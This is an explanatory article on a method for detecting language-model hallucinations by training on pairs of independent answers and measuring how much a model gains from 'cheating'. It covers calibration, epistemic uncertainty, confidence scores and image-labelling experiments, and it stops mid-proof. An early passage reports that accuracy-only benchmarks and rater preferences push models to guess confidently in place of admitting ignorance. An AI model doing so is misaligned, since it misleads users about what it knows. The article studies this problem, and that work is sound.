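# Detecting language-model hallucinations by letting a second answer see the first

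## Why a low probability does not show that a model is ignorant

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it hallucinates when it states a falsehood with confidence. One method for catching hallucinations compares the model to a student in an exam. If the student's guess improves after a look at a neighbour's paper, the student did not know the answer. Likewise, if a model predicts an answer better after it is shown another answer to the same question, it lacked information that the other answer supplied. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. The researchers train a model on pairs of independent answers, then check how much more probable an answer becomes when the model is first shown that same answer. The four researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, released the paper in February 2024 and presented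 it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna.

Newer and better language models still hallucinate, partly for statistical reasons. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model is fitted to a huge body of text, produces errors even when every sentence in the text is true. The errors fall on facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of all birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who select for accuracy also select for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that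 the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones. When Kalai's group asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. Newer models vary a good deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the top scorer in December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so it gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where it failed to give the right one. Two Gemini 4 models did so in 4% of such cases.

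Distrusting answers to which a model assigns a low probability is not a sound way to detect hallucinations, because a low probability does not show that the model is ignorant. The way this check fails explains why it is useful to collect pairs of answers.

### What a low probability can mean

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers: the first token's probability, times the second's given the first, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so it is usual to take natural logarithms and add them up. The sum is the answer's log-probability:

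$$\ln \hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_i \ln \hat p(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, the $w_i$ are the answer's tokens, and the hat marks the model's estimate. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give an answer a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.6. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each additional token either lowers the answer's log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Long answers therefore tend to have low probabilities regardless of their content.

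A bigger problem than length is that a reply can be improbable just because there are many other true things to say. Johnson and colleagues use the example request "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". If a model gives the reply "That is 7" a low probability, it may have no idea whether the digit is 7 or 4, or it may know the digit but also give probability to other true replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". In their experiments, a small model gave the reply "Sure, that's six" a log-probability of −4.798, or about 0.8%, for a digit it had not learned. We can't tell from the 0.8% alone how much of the improbability comes from the digit and how much from the wording.

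The source is whatever the model imitates, such as the people who wrote the answers in its training data. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the source gives answer $y$ to question $x$.

- Suppose first that the digit is 7 and the source picks evenly among fifty true replies. A model that has all of this right gives "That is 7" a probability of 1/50, or 2%. The source's own probability is also 2%. There is nothing left to learn.
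- Now suppose that the source picks evenly among only five phrasings, each of which names the digit. A model that has learned the phrasings and has no clue about the digit gives "That is 7" a probability of 1/10 × 1/5, which is again 2%. But the source's probability is 20% if the digit is 7, and zero if it is anything else.

The two models report the same number for the same sentence. One of them is perfect, and the other will be wrong nine times out of ten when it names a digit. What matters is the distance between $\hat p$ and $p$, and $\hat p$ alone does not contain it. (This is also the sense in which a model "knows" something here: its probabilities match the source's. No claim about understanding comes with the word.)

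Statisticians call these two kinds of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty, such as the second model's uncertainty about the digit, comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and would disappear if those gaps were filled. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in the answers, as when probability is spread over fifty true replies, and more knowledge would not remove it.

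"Epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge and "aleatoric" from the Latin for dice, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They add that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how one models the situation. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but if somebody measures the coin's physical state precisely enough to predict how it lands, the uncertainty turns out to have been ignorance. The method of Johnson and colleagues counts any variation that remains in the source's answers to the exact question asked as aleatoric. If the source is a crowd of experts who disagree about a date, their disagreement is therefore aleatoric, even though only one date is right.

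### Calibration does not settle it

The usual standard for a model's probabilities is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Johnson and colleagues define the property through groups of questions. Put into one group all the questions that the model cannot tell apart, or at any rate treats alike. The model is calibrated if its probability for an answer equals the source's probability for that answer, averaged over the group:

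$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid X) \;\big|\; \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\big]$$

The grouping function $\Phi$ assigns each question to its group, $X$ is a question picked at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average.

The definition allows the groups to be arbitrarily coarse. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated, with all days in a single group. The uninformed π model is also perfectly calibrated, with all the digits it cannot tell apart in one group. The source produces "That is 7" with probability 20% for about a tenth of these digits and never for the rest, so the average is 2%, as the model predicted.

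Calibration is an achievement, but a calibrated model can still be ignorant of a lot. Pretrained models are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The paper also shows that, on facts the training data cannot teach, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated. For example, a calibrated model that has never come across somebody's birthday should spread its probability over the whole calendar, so if it names a date, the date is almost certainly wrong.

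Suppose a calibrated model predicts that a certain coin will land heads with probability 50%. The coin may be fair and the model may have learned this, in which case the prediction could not be better. Or the coin may belong to a group in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. The average over that group is also 50%, so the model is still calibrated, but its prediction is off by 40 percentage points for every coin. Calibration tests cannot detect this error, called the grouping loss, because the errors cancel within the group. Existing methods can show that the grouping loss is at least a certain size, but it is difficult to show that it is no larger.

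A calibrated probability of 100% would at least be reassuring, since an average can reach 100% only if every member of the group does. But free-form answers almost never get a probability that high, because the model's probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. If a true answer has fifty equally likely wordings, even a perfect model gives each one only about 2%.

### Why one answer per question is not enough

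No amount of data can settle this if each question comes with only one answer. Imagine a million numbered coins, each flipped once. In one world, all the coins are fair. In the other, each coin has either a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, with even odds and independently of the other coins. A single flip of a coin from the second world comes up heads with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½. Any given sequence of a million heads and tails is therefore equally likely in both worlds, so no procedure can tell from the flips which world produced them.

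The cross-entropy loss, which models are trained to minimise, does not show the difference either. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that predicts 50% every time has a loss of 0.69 per flip in both worlds. That is the lowest achievable loss with fair coins, but with biased coins a predictor that knew each coin's bias would get down to about 0.33. The lowest achievable loss depends on how random the source is, which nobody knows, so a high loss may come from a bad model or a random source.

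If we assume that coins with neighbouring serial numbers have similar biases, we can estimate a coin's bias by pooling its flips with its neighbours', but the estimate is only as good as the assumption. Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) examines how to put a confidence interval around the probability of a yes-or-no outcome without assuming anything about how the data arise. Predicting the outcome itself is no substitute when outcomes are noisy, since the only safe prediction for a fair coin is "heads or tails". Johnson and colleagues cite this paper to support the claim that, without assumptions about the source, one cannot in general tell from single answers how close a model is to the truth.

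Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty can mislead when their assumptions are wrong. In one toy problem with a numerical input and a yes-or-no answer, the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others, and several standard methods had plenty of data. An ensemble, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among separately trained networks, showed little disagreement in a region where all the networks missed the true curve. A Gaussian process classifier, which assumes a certain smoothness in the curve, was also confident and wrong there. Evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs its own estimate of its uncertainty, had the opposite problem and reported high uncertainty where it fitted well. A toy problem cannot show how often this happens in practice. But large models surely underfit somewhere, and agreement among several copies of a model is weak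 evidence if they all make the same error.

A second flip of each coin would separate the two worlds, and that is the reason for training on pairs.

### Statistical hallucinations

Johnson and colleagues also define hallucination in terms of the source, so their notion is narrower than the everyday one. A statistical hallucination is an answer that the source would never give, so that $p(y \mid x) = 0$. The source in the π example produces only true statements, so the clueless model commits a statistical hallucination when it outputs "That is 7" and the digit is 4.

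When the source is less truthful, a false answer may not be a hallucination in this sense. If many of the people behind the training data believe a myth, a model that repeats it is imitating them correctly, so the myth does not count. Kalai and colleagues list the copying of errors from training data among the known causes of false output. Strictly speaking, the falsehood need not even be common, because any probability above zero is enough to exempt it, even that of an error the source makes once in a million answers.

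The notion also covers things that are not statements. Johnson and colleagues include unsafe actions that the source would avoid, such as stepping onto thin ice when every demonstrator who could see the ice walked around it. An arithmetic error counts if the source would have calculated correctly. Taken literally, the definition also includes a true sentence in a garbled form that the source would never use.

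A statistical hallucination also differs from text that the training data do not support, which is another common meaning of "hallucination". The training data are a finite sample from the source, so they can lack a sentence that the source would readily produce. This happens whenever a model correctly answers a question that nobody had asked before.

The choice of source therefore matters a great deal. A test for statistical hallucinations has the large practical advantage of needing no judge of truth, but it can only detect where a model departs from the source it learned from. That comes close to detecting falsehoods if careful experts wrote the source, but if the source is the internet at large, the test will miss popular errors.

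## Training a model on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues change almost nothing except the training data to get a model to report its own ignorance. Every question comes with two answers that the source gave independently. In practice, these might come from two experts, the second of whom has not seen the first's answer. Some papers call such a pair a 2-snapshot. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second answer from the question and the first answer.

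### How the training works

For text, the question and both answers go into a single sequence. One sequence in the π experiment held a request for digit 126, then the reply "That's the number four", then the reply "That's spelled with 4 letters". The question's tokens do not count towards the loss, but the tokens of both answers do. With $y_1$ for the first answer and $y_2$ for the second, the loss is

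$$-\ln \hat p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = -\ln \hat p(y_1 \mid x) - \ln \hat p(y_2 \mid y_1, x)$$

The average of this over all the pairs is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so a standard training program can minimise it. The loss has no explicit term for uncertainty, and the training data doesn't need labels for which questions are hard.

Johnson and colleagues pad each answer with blanks to a fixed length, so that the second answer always starts at the same place. This turned out to matter because, without padding, the second answer's starting point would shift with the length of the first. That shift would make the second answer harder to predict for a reason unrelated to knowledge, and would add noise to comparisons of the model's predictions for the same text in the two positions.

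That comparison is what the training is for. A model that has finished training needs no second answer from the source. One takes a single answer, puts it in the first position and scores the same text again in the second. This is self-cheating, and the rise in probability shows how much the model gained by looking. (Dividing one probability by the other gives a confidence score.)

### Why cheating pays only where knowledge is missing

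A model that cannot tell which of the numbered coins have a 90% chance of heads and which have a 10% chance predicts 50% on the first flip, with a loss of 0.69. If that flip is heads, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the probability of heads on the second flip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Predicting 82% after heads and 18% after tails gives the model an average loss of 0.47 on the second flip, compared with 0.69 if it ignores the first.

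With fair coins, the second flip lands heads half of the time regardless of the first. A model that still predicted a repeat with 82% probability would have a loss of 0.96, compared with 0.69 if it predicted 50%. Training therefore pushes the model towards ignoring the first flip.

The loss also penalises too much copying. With the biased coins, a model that predicted a repeat with 99% probability would have a loss of 0.84 on the second flip, which is worse than if it had ignored the first flip. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, so the model does best when it adjusts its prediction by exactly as much as the first answer justifies.

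Now suppose the model learns to recognise each biased coin by its serial number. For a coin that favours heads, it predicts a 90% chance of heads before seeing any flips, and it should still predict 90% after seeing one. Seeing the first flip no longer helps it predict the second, even though the flips are as random as before.

An earlier method, *ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022), also gave networks an answer as an extra input. It trained them to produce the correct output both from the input alone and from the input plus that same correct output. In use, the network makes a prediction, then predicts again with its first prediction as the extra input. A large change between the two is a sign of error. On two sets of small images, the size of the change correlated with the actual error at more than 0.9.

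This logic has a gap, though, because the hint always equals the target during training. A network could perfect its second prediction by copying the hint, without learning anything about the input. Such a network would never change its prediction, and the method would report certainty everywhere. The method works to the extent that real networks don't learn only to copy, and that they respond erratically to a wrong hint because it is unlike anything in their training. Using an independent answer as the hint removes this reliance, because copying then increases the training loss whenever the source's answers vary. It also allows for real variety in the answers, whereas Durasov and colleagues treat each input as having one correct output.

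### From pairs to the size of the error

The coins suggest that the amount of cheating measures how much the model is missing. Johnson and colleagues prove an exact version of this. A pair-trained model is calibrated if the probability it gives to a pair of answers equals the source's probability of producing that pair, averaged over the group of questions that the model treats alike. For any one question the two answers are independent, so the source's probability for the pair is a product:

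$$\hat p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y_1 \mid X)\, p(y_2 \mid X) \;\big|\; \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\big]$$

Add this up over all possible second answers. The factor $p(y_2 \mid X)$ sums to 1, and what remains is the group average of $p(y_1 \mid X)$, which is just a calibrated prediction of a single answer. The same works for the other position. So the model supplies the average of the products and also the two averages taken separately. Subtracting the product of the averages from the average of the products gives, by the textbook formula, a covariance:

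$$\hat p(y_1, y_2 \mid x) - \hat p(y_1 \mid x)\,\hat p(y_2 \mid x) = \mathrm{Cov}\big[\,p(y_1 \mid X),\; p(y_2 \mid X) \;\big|\; \Phi(X) = \Phi(x)\,\big]$$

The left-hand side is computed entirely from the model's outputs, while the right-hand side depends on the source's true probabilities, which nobody observes. A predictor is second-order calibrated if it reports both the average of the true probabilities in each group and their covariance. This result, Theorem 3.2 of the paper, shows that calibration on pairs is enough to achieve that. The converse also holds, because adding the product of a second-order calibrated predictor's single-answer predictions to its covariance gives a calibrated prediction for pairs. Any other method that achieved second-order calibration would therefore contain a calibrated pair predictor.

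The most useful case is the one in which both answers are the same. The covariance is then a variance, which Johnson's group call the cheat-corrected variance:

$$V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y, y \mid x) - \hat p(y \mid x)^2$$

Because a calibrated prediction sits at the group's average, $V$ is the average squared distance between the prediction and the truth within the group. This is the error that ordinary calibration tests miss. For the two kinds of coin, the calculation goes as follows:

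| | Biased coins that the model cannot tell apart | Coins that the model knows to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on both flips | ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Heads after heads | 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Covariance | 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 | 0 |

The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, and the 50% prediction is indeed off by 40 percentage points for every biased coin.

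The same calculation distinguishes the two models that each gave "That is 7" a probability of 2%. For the model that can identify the digit, seeing that reply first adds no information, so it predicts 2% again and $V$ is zero. For the model that cannot, the first answer reveals the digit, and the probability of the same reply rises to 20%. Its $V$ is 0.02 × 0.20 − 0.02² = 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical error of six percentage points in a prediction of 2%.

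$V$ is an average over a group, so it does not show how the error is distributed within the group. Suppose that 36% of the coins are fair, 32% always land heads and 32% always land tails. The probability of two heads is again 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, and $V$ is again 0.16, but the 50% prediction is now exactly right for the fair coins and off by 50 points for the others. Distinguishing this mix from the original one takes at least four flips per coin. The probability of four heads is 0.343 in this mix and 0.328 in the original.

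Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the theory to any number $k$ of answers per question. For yes-or-no questions, they show that calibration on sets of $k$ answers determines the group averages of the first $k$ powers of the true probability. Pairs determine the average and the average square, which together give the variance. As $k$ grows, the model's estimate approaches the full distribution of true probabilities in the group. The error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many answers, and further answers add less than the large gain from the second.

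Pairs are also enough to split the total uncertainty into its two kinds, as long as the measure of uncertainty is a variance or something close to it. From the model's point of view, a single flip of a biased coin from the original mix has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 is epistemic, and the remaining 0.09 is the variance of a coin whose bias is known (0.9 × 0.1), which learning cannot remove.

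Researchers had used repeated answers for this kind of split before. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which deals mainly with numerical predictions, trains an extra predictor to estimate the main model's error on each input, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. If each input has several independent outcomes, their spread gives the noise estimate. With two outcomes, half of their squared difference is right on average. The extra predictors must themselves be accurate, and the paper's guarantee for the noise estimate applies in the limit of successful learning. Narimatsu, Ozawa and Kumano (2023), in *Collision Probability Matching Loss for Disentangling Epistemic Uncertainty from Aleatoric Uncertainty*, used agreement among annotators to estimate the aleatoric part for a classification task as a whole. Theorem 3.2 gives an estimate for each group of inputs and requires calibration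 only at the level at which the model can tell inputs apart.

### What makes two answers a pair

Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Either the scans that get this prediction are ambiguous, or the model cannot distinguish the half that clearly call for a cast from the half that clearly do not. A second doctor's opinion on each scan shows which is true, because the doctors will disagree about half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

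This works only if the doctors judge independently, and whether they do depends on what is held fixed. If both doctors have read the patient's notes but the model sees only the scan, their opinions will agree more often than the scan alone would explain. The model can then improve its prediction of the second opinion by looking at the first, and it will count as ignorant of whatever the notes contain. Johnson and colleagues accept this consequence and define the question as whatever information makes the two answers independent draws from the same distribution. The question therefore includes anything the two answerers share, even if nobody wrote it down or showed it to the model, while anything that differs independently between them counts as variety in the answers. In their thin-ice task, for instance, both demonstrators in a pair faced the same ice, but the model's map hid the dangerous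 patch half of the time. The position of the patch was part of the question, so not knowing it counted as ignorance.

They regard this as a strength because one can specify what a model ought to know by choosing whom to ask. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means a careless choice of answerers changes what the score measures.

If the same person writes both answers, the test also measures how well the model can predict that person's habits. A writer who opens every reply with "Sure" will do so in both answers, and the test will count the model as ignorant because it could not tell who was writing.

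Plain copying distorts the error estimate more. If the second result is copied from the first in a fifth of the pairs of fair coin flips, the probability of two heads is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, so $V$ is 0.05. The model's estimate of its typical error would then be 22 percentage points, even though its prediction is exactly right. Web pages that borrow from one another would have this effect.

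The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it hides what the model doesn't know. People often make it when compiling a dataset with several answers per question, by removing duplicates or asking the second person for something different. With the biased coins, 82% of unfiltered pairs match. If a cleaning step removed 78% of the matching pairs, all four combinations of heads and tails would become equally common, and the biased coins would look fair. The predictions of a model trained on the remaining pairs would indicate that it had nothing left to learn.

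Johnson and colleagues compare the requirement to randomisation in a medical trial. An experimenter who assigns treatments at random can estimate a drug's average effect without a theory of how it works. Likewise, a researcher who controls how the answers are produced can separate noise from ignorance without assumptions about their source. Without that control, the researcher has to argue for independence another way.

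Pairs are easiest to get where people already label data, since one can show each item to several annotators. Biologists routinely repeat an assay to see how much the result varies, which also produces pairs. Developers who train a small model to imitate a large one can draw many answers to each question from the large model, but those answers then become the standard for correctness, so the large model's errors no longer count as errors. A model cannot supply its own pairs, because two samples from its predictions for a question are independent given everything the model can distinguish. A model trained on such pairs would learn never to cheat by using the first answer to predict the second.

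Some questions can be answered only once. For example, nobody can rerun a patient's illness to see whether the patient would recover again. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that no other method could get around this limit, for the same reason that nobody could tell the two worlds apart from single coin flips. Most text on the internet also lacks a second, independent answer. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training for which developers often commission answers anyway.

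### A test on ambiguous photographs

Checking a model's estimate of its own error requires the true probabilities, or something close to them. CIFAR-10H approximates them with labels from more than 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Some images are so blurry that people disagree about them. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. A model's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty should therefore be low for an image it has learned to recognize as ambiguous, and high for an image that people find clear but it has not learned to classify.

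Johnson and colleagues first trained their models on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images outside CIFAR-10H, with three labels each, then fine-tuned them on half of CIFAR-10H and kept the other 5,000 images for evaluation. At every training step they picked two of an image's labels at random. They gave the rival methods the same two labels as separate examples, so the pair-trained models had no more data than the others. But the pairs changed from step to step, so all the models were trained on more than two labels per image during fine-tuning. A project with only two labels per image would have less data to learn from.

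With ten labels there are only 100 possible pairs, and the pair-trained network outputs a probability for each in a ten-by-ten grid. Adding up a row gives the predicted probability of a single label. Subtracting the square of that sum from the row's diagonal cell gives $V$. One version used an ordinary image network, and the other used SNGP, a design that helps a network detect how far an input is from its training data.

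The main measure was the second-order calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sorted all combinations of image and label by predicted squared error, divided them into 100 equal bins, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the average actual squared error. They then averaged the gaps and multiplied by the number of labels. Fifty annotators are only a sample, so the researchers corrected the actual error for sampling noise by counting how often two different annotators had chosen the same label, which is also the idea behind the training.

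They also built a harder variant. They split each label into three, so that "dog" became dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3 in fixed proportions, which adds randomness that no model can remove. And they scrambled the pixels in the middle of every image, always in the same way. Since one could in principle undo the scrambling, it leaves the true probabilities unchanged and adds only ignorance. The results, averaged over eight training runs with different random seeds, were:

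| Method | Calibration error | Predicted / actual squared error | Calibration error, harder variant | Predicted / actual, harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-trained, SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 / 0.150 |
| Pair-trained, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 / 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
| SNGP with its own variance estimate | 0.048 | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 / 0.145 |
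| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 / 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 / 0.163 |
| Single network, all uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.076 | 0.142 / 0.065 | 0.521 | 0.682 / 0.161 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.377 | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 / 0.418 |

(An Epinet is a small add-on network with a random input. How much the predictions vary with that input serves as the measure of uncertainty.)

The ensemble's actual squared error nearly tripled on the harder variant, from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. Its ordinary calibration also barely changed, so someone watching only the estimate and the calibration would not have known that the networks now fitted the data much worse. The pair-trained SNGP model's estimate rose along with its error. The margins also far exceed the variation between seeds, which was 0.002 or less for the pair-trained models' calibration error.

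The pair-trained SNGP model made better estimates without losing accuracy. It picked the standard label for 94.9% of the images, the same as the ensemble and the ordinary SNGP model. When the pair-trained model used the ordinary network instead, the calibration error was twice as high, and the model underestimated its squared error by about a quarter.

When the researchers made only one of the two changes, with a single training run for each, the pair-trained models' advantage was less consistent. With the extra labels alone, they scored 0.009 and 0.010, against 0.017 for the best rival. With the scrambling alone, the pair-trained SNGP model was still the best at 0.029, but the ordinary pair-trained network scored 0.056, narrowly losing to the single network that counts all uncertainty as ignorance, which scored 0.051. This makes sense because scrambling makes most of the uncertainty ignorance,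 so a method that counts all of it as ignorance will be nearly right.

All of these images resembled the training data. Pair training alone does not detect unfamiliar kinds of input. In the toy problem that misled the ensemble and the Gaussian process, a pair-trained network correctly predicted a large error in the region it fitted badly. But it was overconfident outside the range of its training data, where it had no pairs to learn from.

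### Keeping the variance from going negative

A variance cannot be negative, but $V$ is the difference between two outputs of a network, and the ordinary loss does not prevent it from falling below zero. Suppose a model gives two heads a probability of 0.2, two tails 0.2, and each of the mixed results 0.3. Heads on one flip then has a probability of 0.5, and $V$ is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The model is predicting that the second flip will tend to differ from the first, which is impossible for two independent flips of the same coin, even if the coin's bias is unknown. On the small CIFAR-10H dataset, the pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted and made such predictions.

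Johnson and colleagues discourage them with a penalty on the grid of pair probabilities. If the grid is calibrated, it is an average of grids that each come from multiplying a list of true probabilities by itself, and such an average has no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses.) A grid with no negative eigenvalues, in turn, cannot produce a negative $V$. So at each training step they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and add to the loss

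$$10 \sum_i \min\{0, \lambda_i\}^2$$

The grid in the coin example has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.1, so its penalty would be 0.1. A calibrated model has no penalty, so the penalty does not pull the model away from the right solution. The method also makes the grid symmetric by adding it to its mirror image before converting it to probabilities, because the order of two independent answers carries no information.

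Neither device carries over easily to text. A grid with a row for every possible sentence would be far too large to compute, so a language model has to learn both properties from the pairs. Its estimates can violate these properties, which the two devices helped the image models satisfy.

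## Turning two log-probabilities into a confidence score

The image models output a grid of 100 pair probabilities, but scoring one answer takes only two numbers. A pair-trained language model can supply both the probability of the answer given the question alone and its probability given the question and a copy of the answer. Johnson and colleagues use these to calculate a confidence score $C$ and the variance $V$.

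### Scoring one answer twice

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the question $x$, let it write one answer $y$, and stop it before it begins another.
2. Place two copies of $y$ after the question, with the same padding as in training.
3. Run the model over the whole sequence and record the log-probability of every token.
4. Add up the log-probabilities for the first copy, which gives $\ln p_1$, and separately for the second copy, which gives $\ln p_2$.
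5. Subtract the second sum from the first and exponentiate the result.

Nobody has to sample a different second answer. The same text is scored in both positions, so $p_1$ stands for $\hat p(y \mid x)$ and $p_2$ for $\hat p(y \mid y, x)$. The result is the cheat-corrected confidence:

$$C = \frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\,\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}$$

(If $p_1$ is zero, $C$ is zero by definition.) The variance uses the same two numbers:

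$$V = p_1\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

This is the same $V$ as before, since $p_1 p_2$ is the predicted probability that the source gives $y$ twice.

For example, the small π model gave "Sure, that's six" a log-probability of −4.798 for a digit it had not learned. With a copy of that reply in its context, the log-probability rose to −3.429. Subtracting the second value from the first gives −1.369, so $C$ is 0.25.

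The order of operations in step 5 matters for long answers. A 300-token answer whose tokens average a log-probability of −3 has a total of −900, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $e^{-900}$ to zero. Dividing two such probabilities would mean dividing zero by zero, but subtracting their logarithms still works.

### What the ratio measures

Fix an answer $y$, and let $p$ be the source's true probability of giving it to a question picked at random from the group that the model treats alike. If the model is calibrated on pairs, $p_1$ is the group average $\mathbb{E}[p]$, and the predicted probability of getting $y$ twice is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of $y$ after $y$:

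$$p_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

This is also an average of $p$ over the group, but a weighted one. Questions that often produce $y$ count for more, because they are the likelier explanation once $y$ has appeared. Substituting into the definition of $C$ gives

$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}$$

The denominator exceeds the numerator by the variance of $p$, which cannot be negative, so a calibrated model's $C$ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only if the variance is zero. In that case $p$ is the same for every question in the group, and the model's prediction is exactly right. (Trained models are not perfectly calibrated, and some measured scores do exceed 1.)

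The same formula can be written in terms of $V$:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + V/p_1^2}$$

Since $\sqrt{V}$ is the typical error in the predicted probability, $C$ depends only on the ratio of that error to the predicted probability. $C$ is 0.9 when the error is a third of the predicted probability, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.1 when the error is three times as large.

All of this requires the model to estimate the averages of $p$ and $p^2$ correctly. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee et al., 2026) defines the calibration error for yes-or-no questions as the sum of the average errors in the two. In one of the paper's examples, half the pictures in a set show clear vases and half show clear faces, and the model cannot tell them apart. It predicts "vase" with probability 50%, the variance is 0.25, and $C$ is 0.5. A model that reported a variance of zero, as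 if every picture were ambiguous, would get a worthless $C$ of 1.

### A digit the model has not learned

Suppose a question asks for a digit of π, and a model assigns equal probability to all ten digits. Suppose also that the model assigns the correct probability to each wording the source might use for a given digit, and that the source says "That is 7" with probability 0.05 when the digit is 7. The model then gives this reply a probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A first copy of the reply reveals the digit and leaves only the wording uncertain, so the probability of a second copy rises to 0.05. The score is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1.

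Other replies to the same question get different scores. Except in the last row, the source uses the wording with probability 0.05 whenever the reply is true:

| Reply | Does the model know the digit? | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $C$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 7" | No | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.000225 |
| "That is 7" | Yes, it is 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| "It is even" | No | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.000625 |
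| "It is spelled with 4 letters" | No | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0006 |
| "Reply hazy, try again" | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Of the ten digits, five are even and four (zero, four, five and nine) have four letters. In each of the first four rows, $C$ is the probability that the claim is true, given the information the model has. This is because if a claim is true for a share $q$ of the questions in the group, and the source uses that wording with probability $s$ whenever the claim is true, then $p_1 = qs$ and $p_2 = s$, so $C = q$. The factor $s$ cancels, which makes the score more useful than a plain probability. If the wording were ten times rarer, both probabilities would fall by a factor of ten and $C$ would stay the same.

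The score therefore applies to a particular claim rather than to the question. A model that knows nothing about a digit can still be 50% confident that it is even, and can be certain of a reply that doesn't commit to anything. The source in the π experiment replies "Reply hazy, try again" 1% of the time whatever the digit is, so a calibrated model learns nothing about the digit from seeing that reply, and $C$ is 1. A high score means that the source would give the reply, but the reply may still be uninformative.

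The table also shows why $V$ is a poor way to compare answers. "It is even" has nearly three times the $V$ of "That is 7", although it is five times as likely to be true. $V$ measures absolute error, so an improbable answer can have a small $V$ just because its probability is small. Long texts are so improbable that their $V$ is practically zero whether they are true or not.

### Why 1 − C limits the rate of hallucination

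In the digit example, $1 - C$ is exactly the chance that the reply is false. In general, it is an upper limit on the chance of a statistical hallucination if the model is calibrated on pairs. The proof for a fixed answer $y$ is short.

Let $I$ be 1 for questions to which the source might answer $y$, meaning that $p > 0$, and 0 for questions to which it never would. Multiplying $p$ by $I$ changes nothing, because $I$ is zero only where $p$ already is. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares. Therefore

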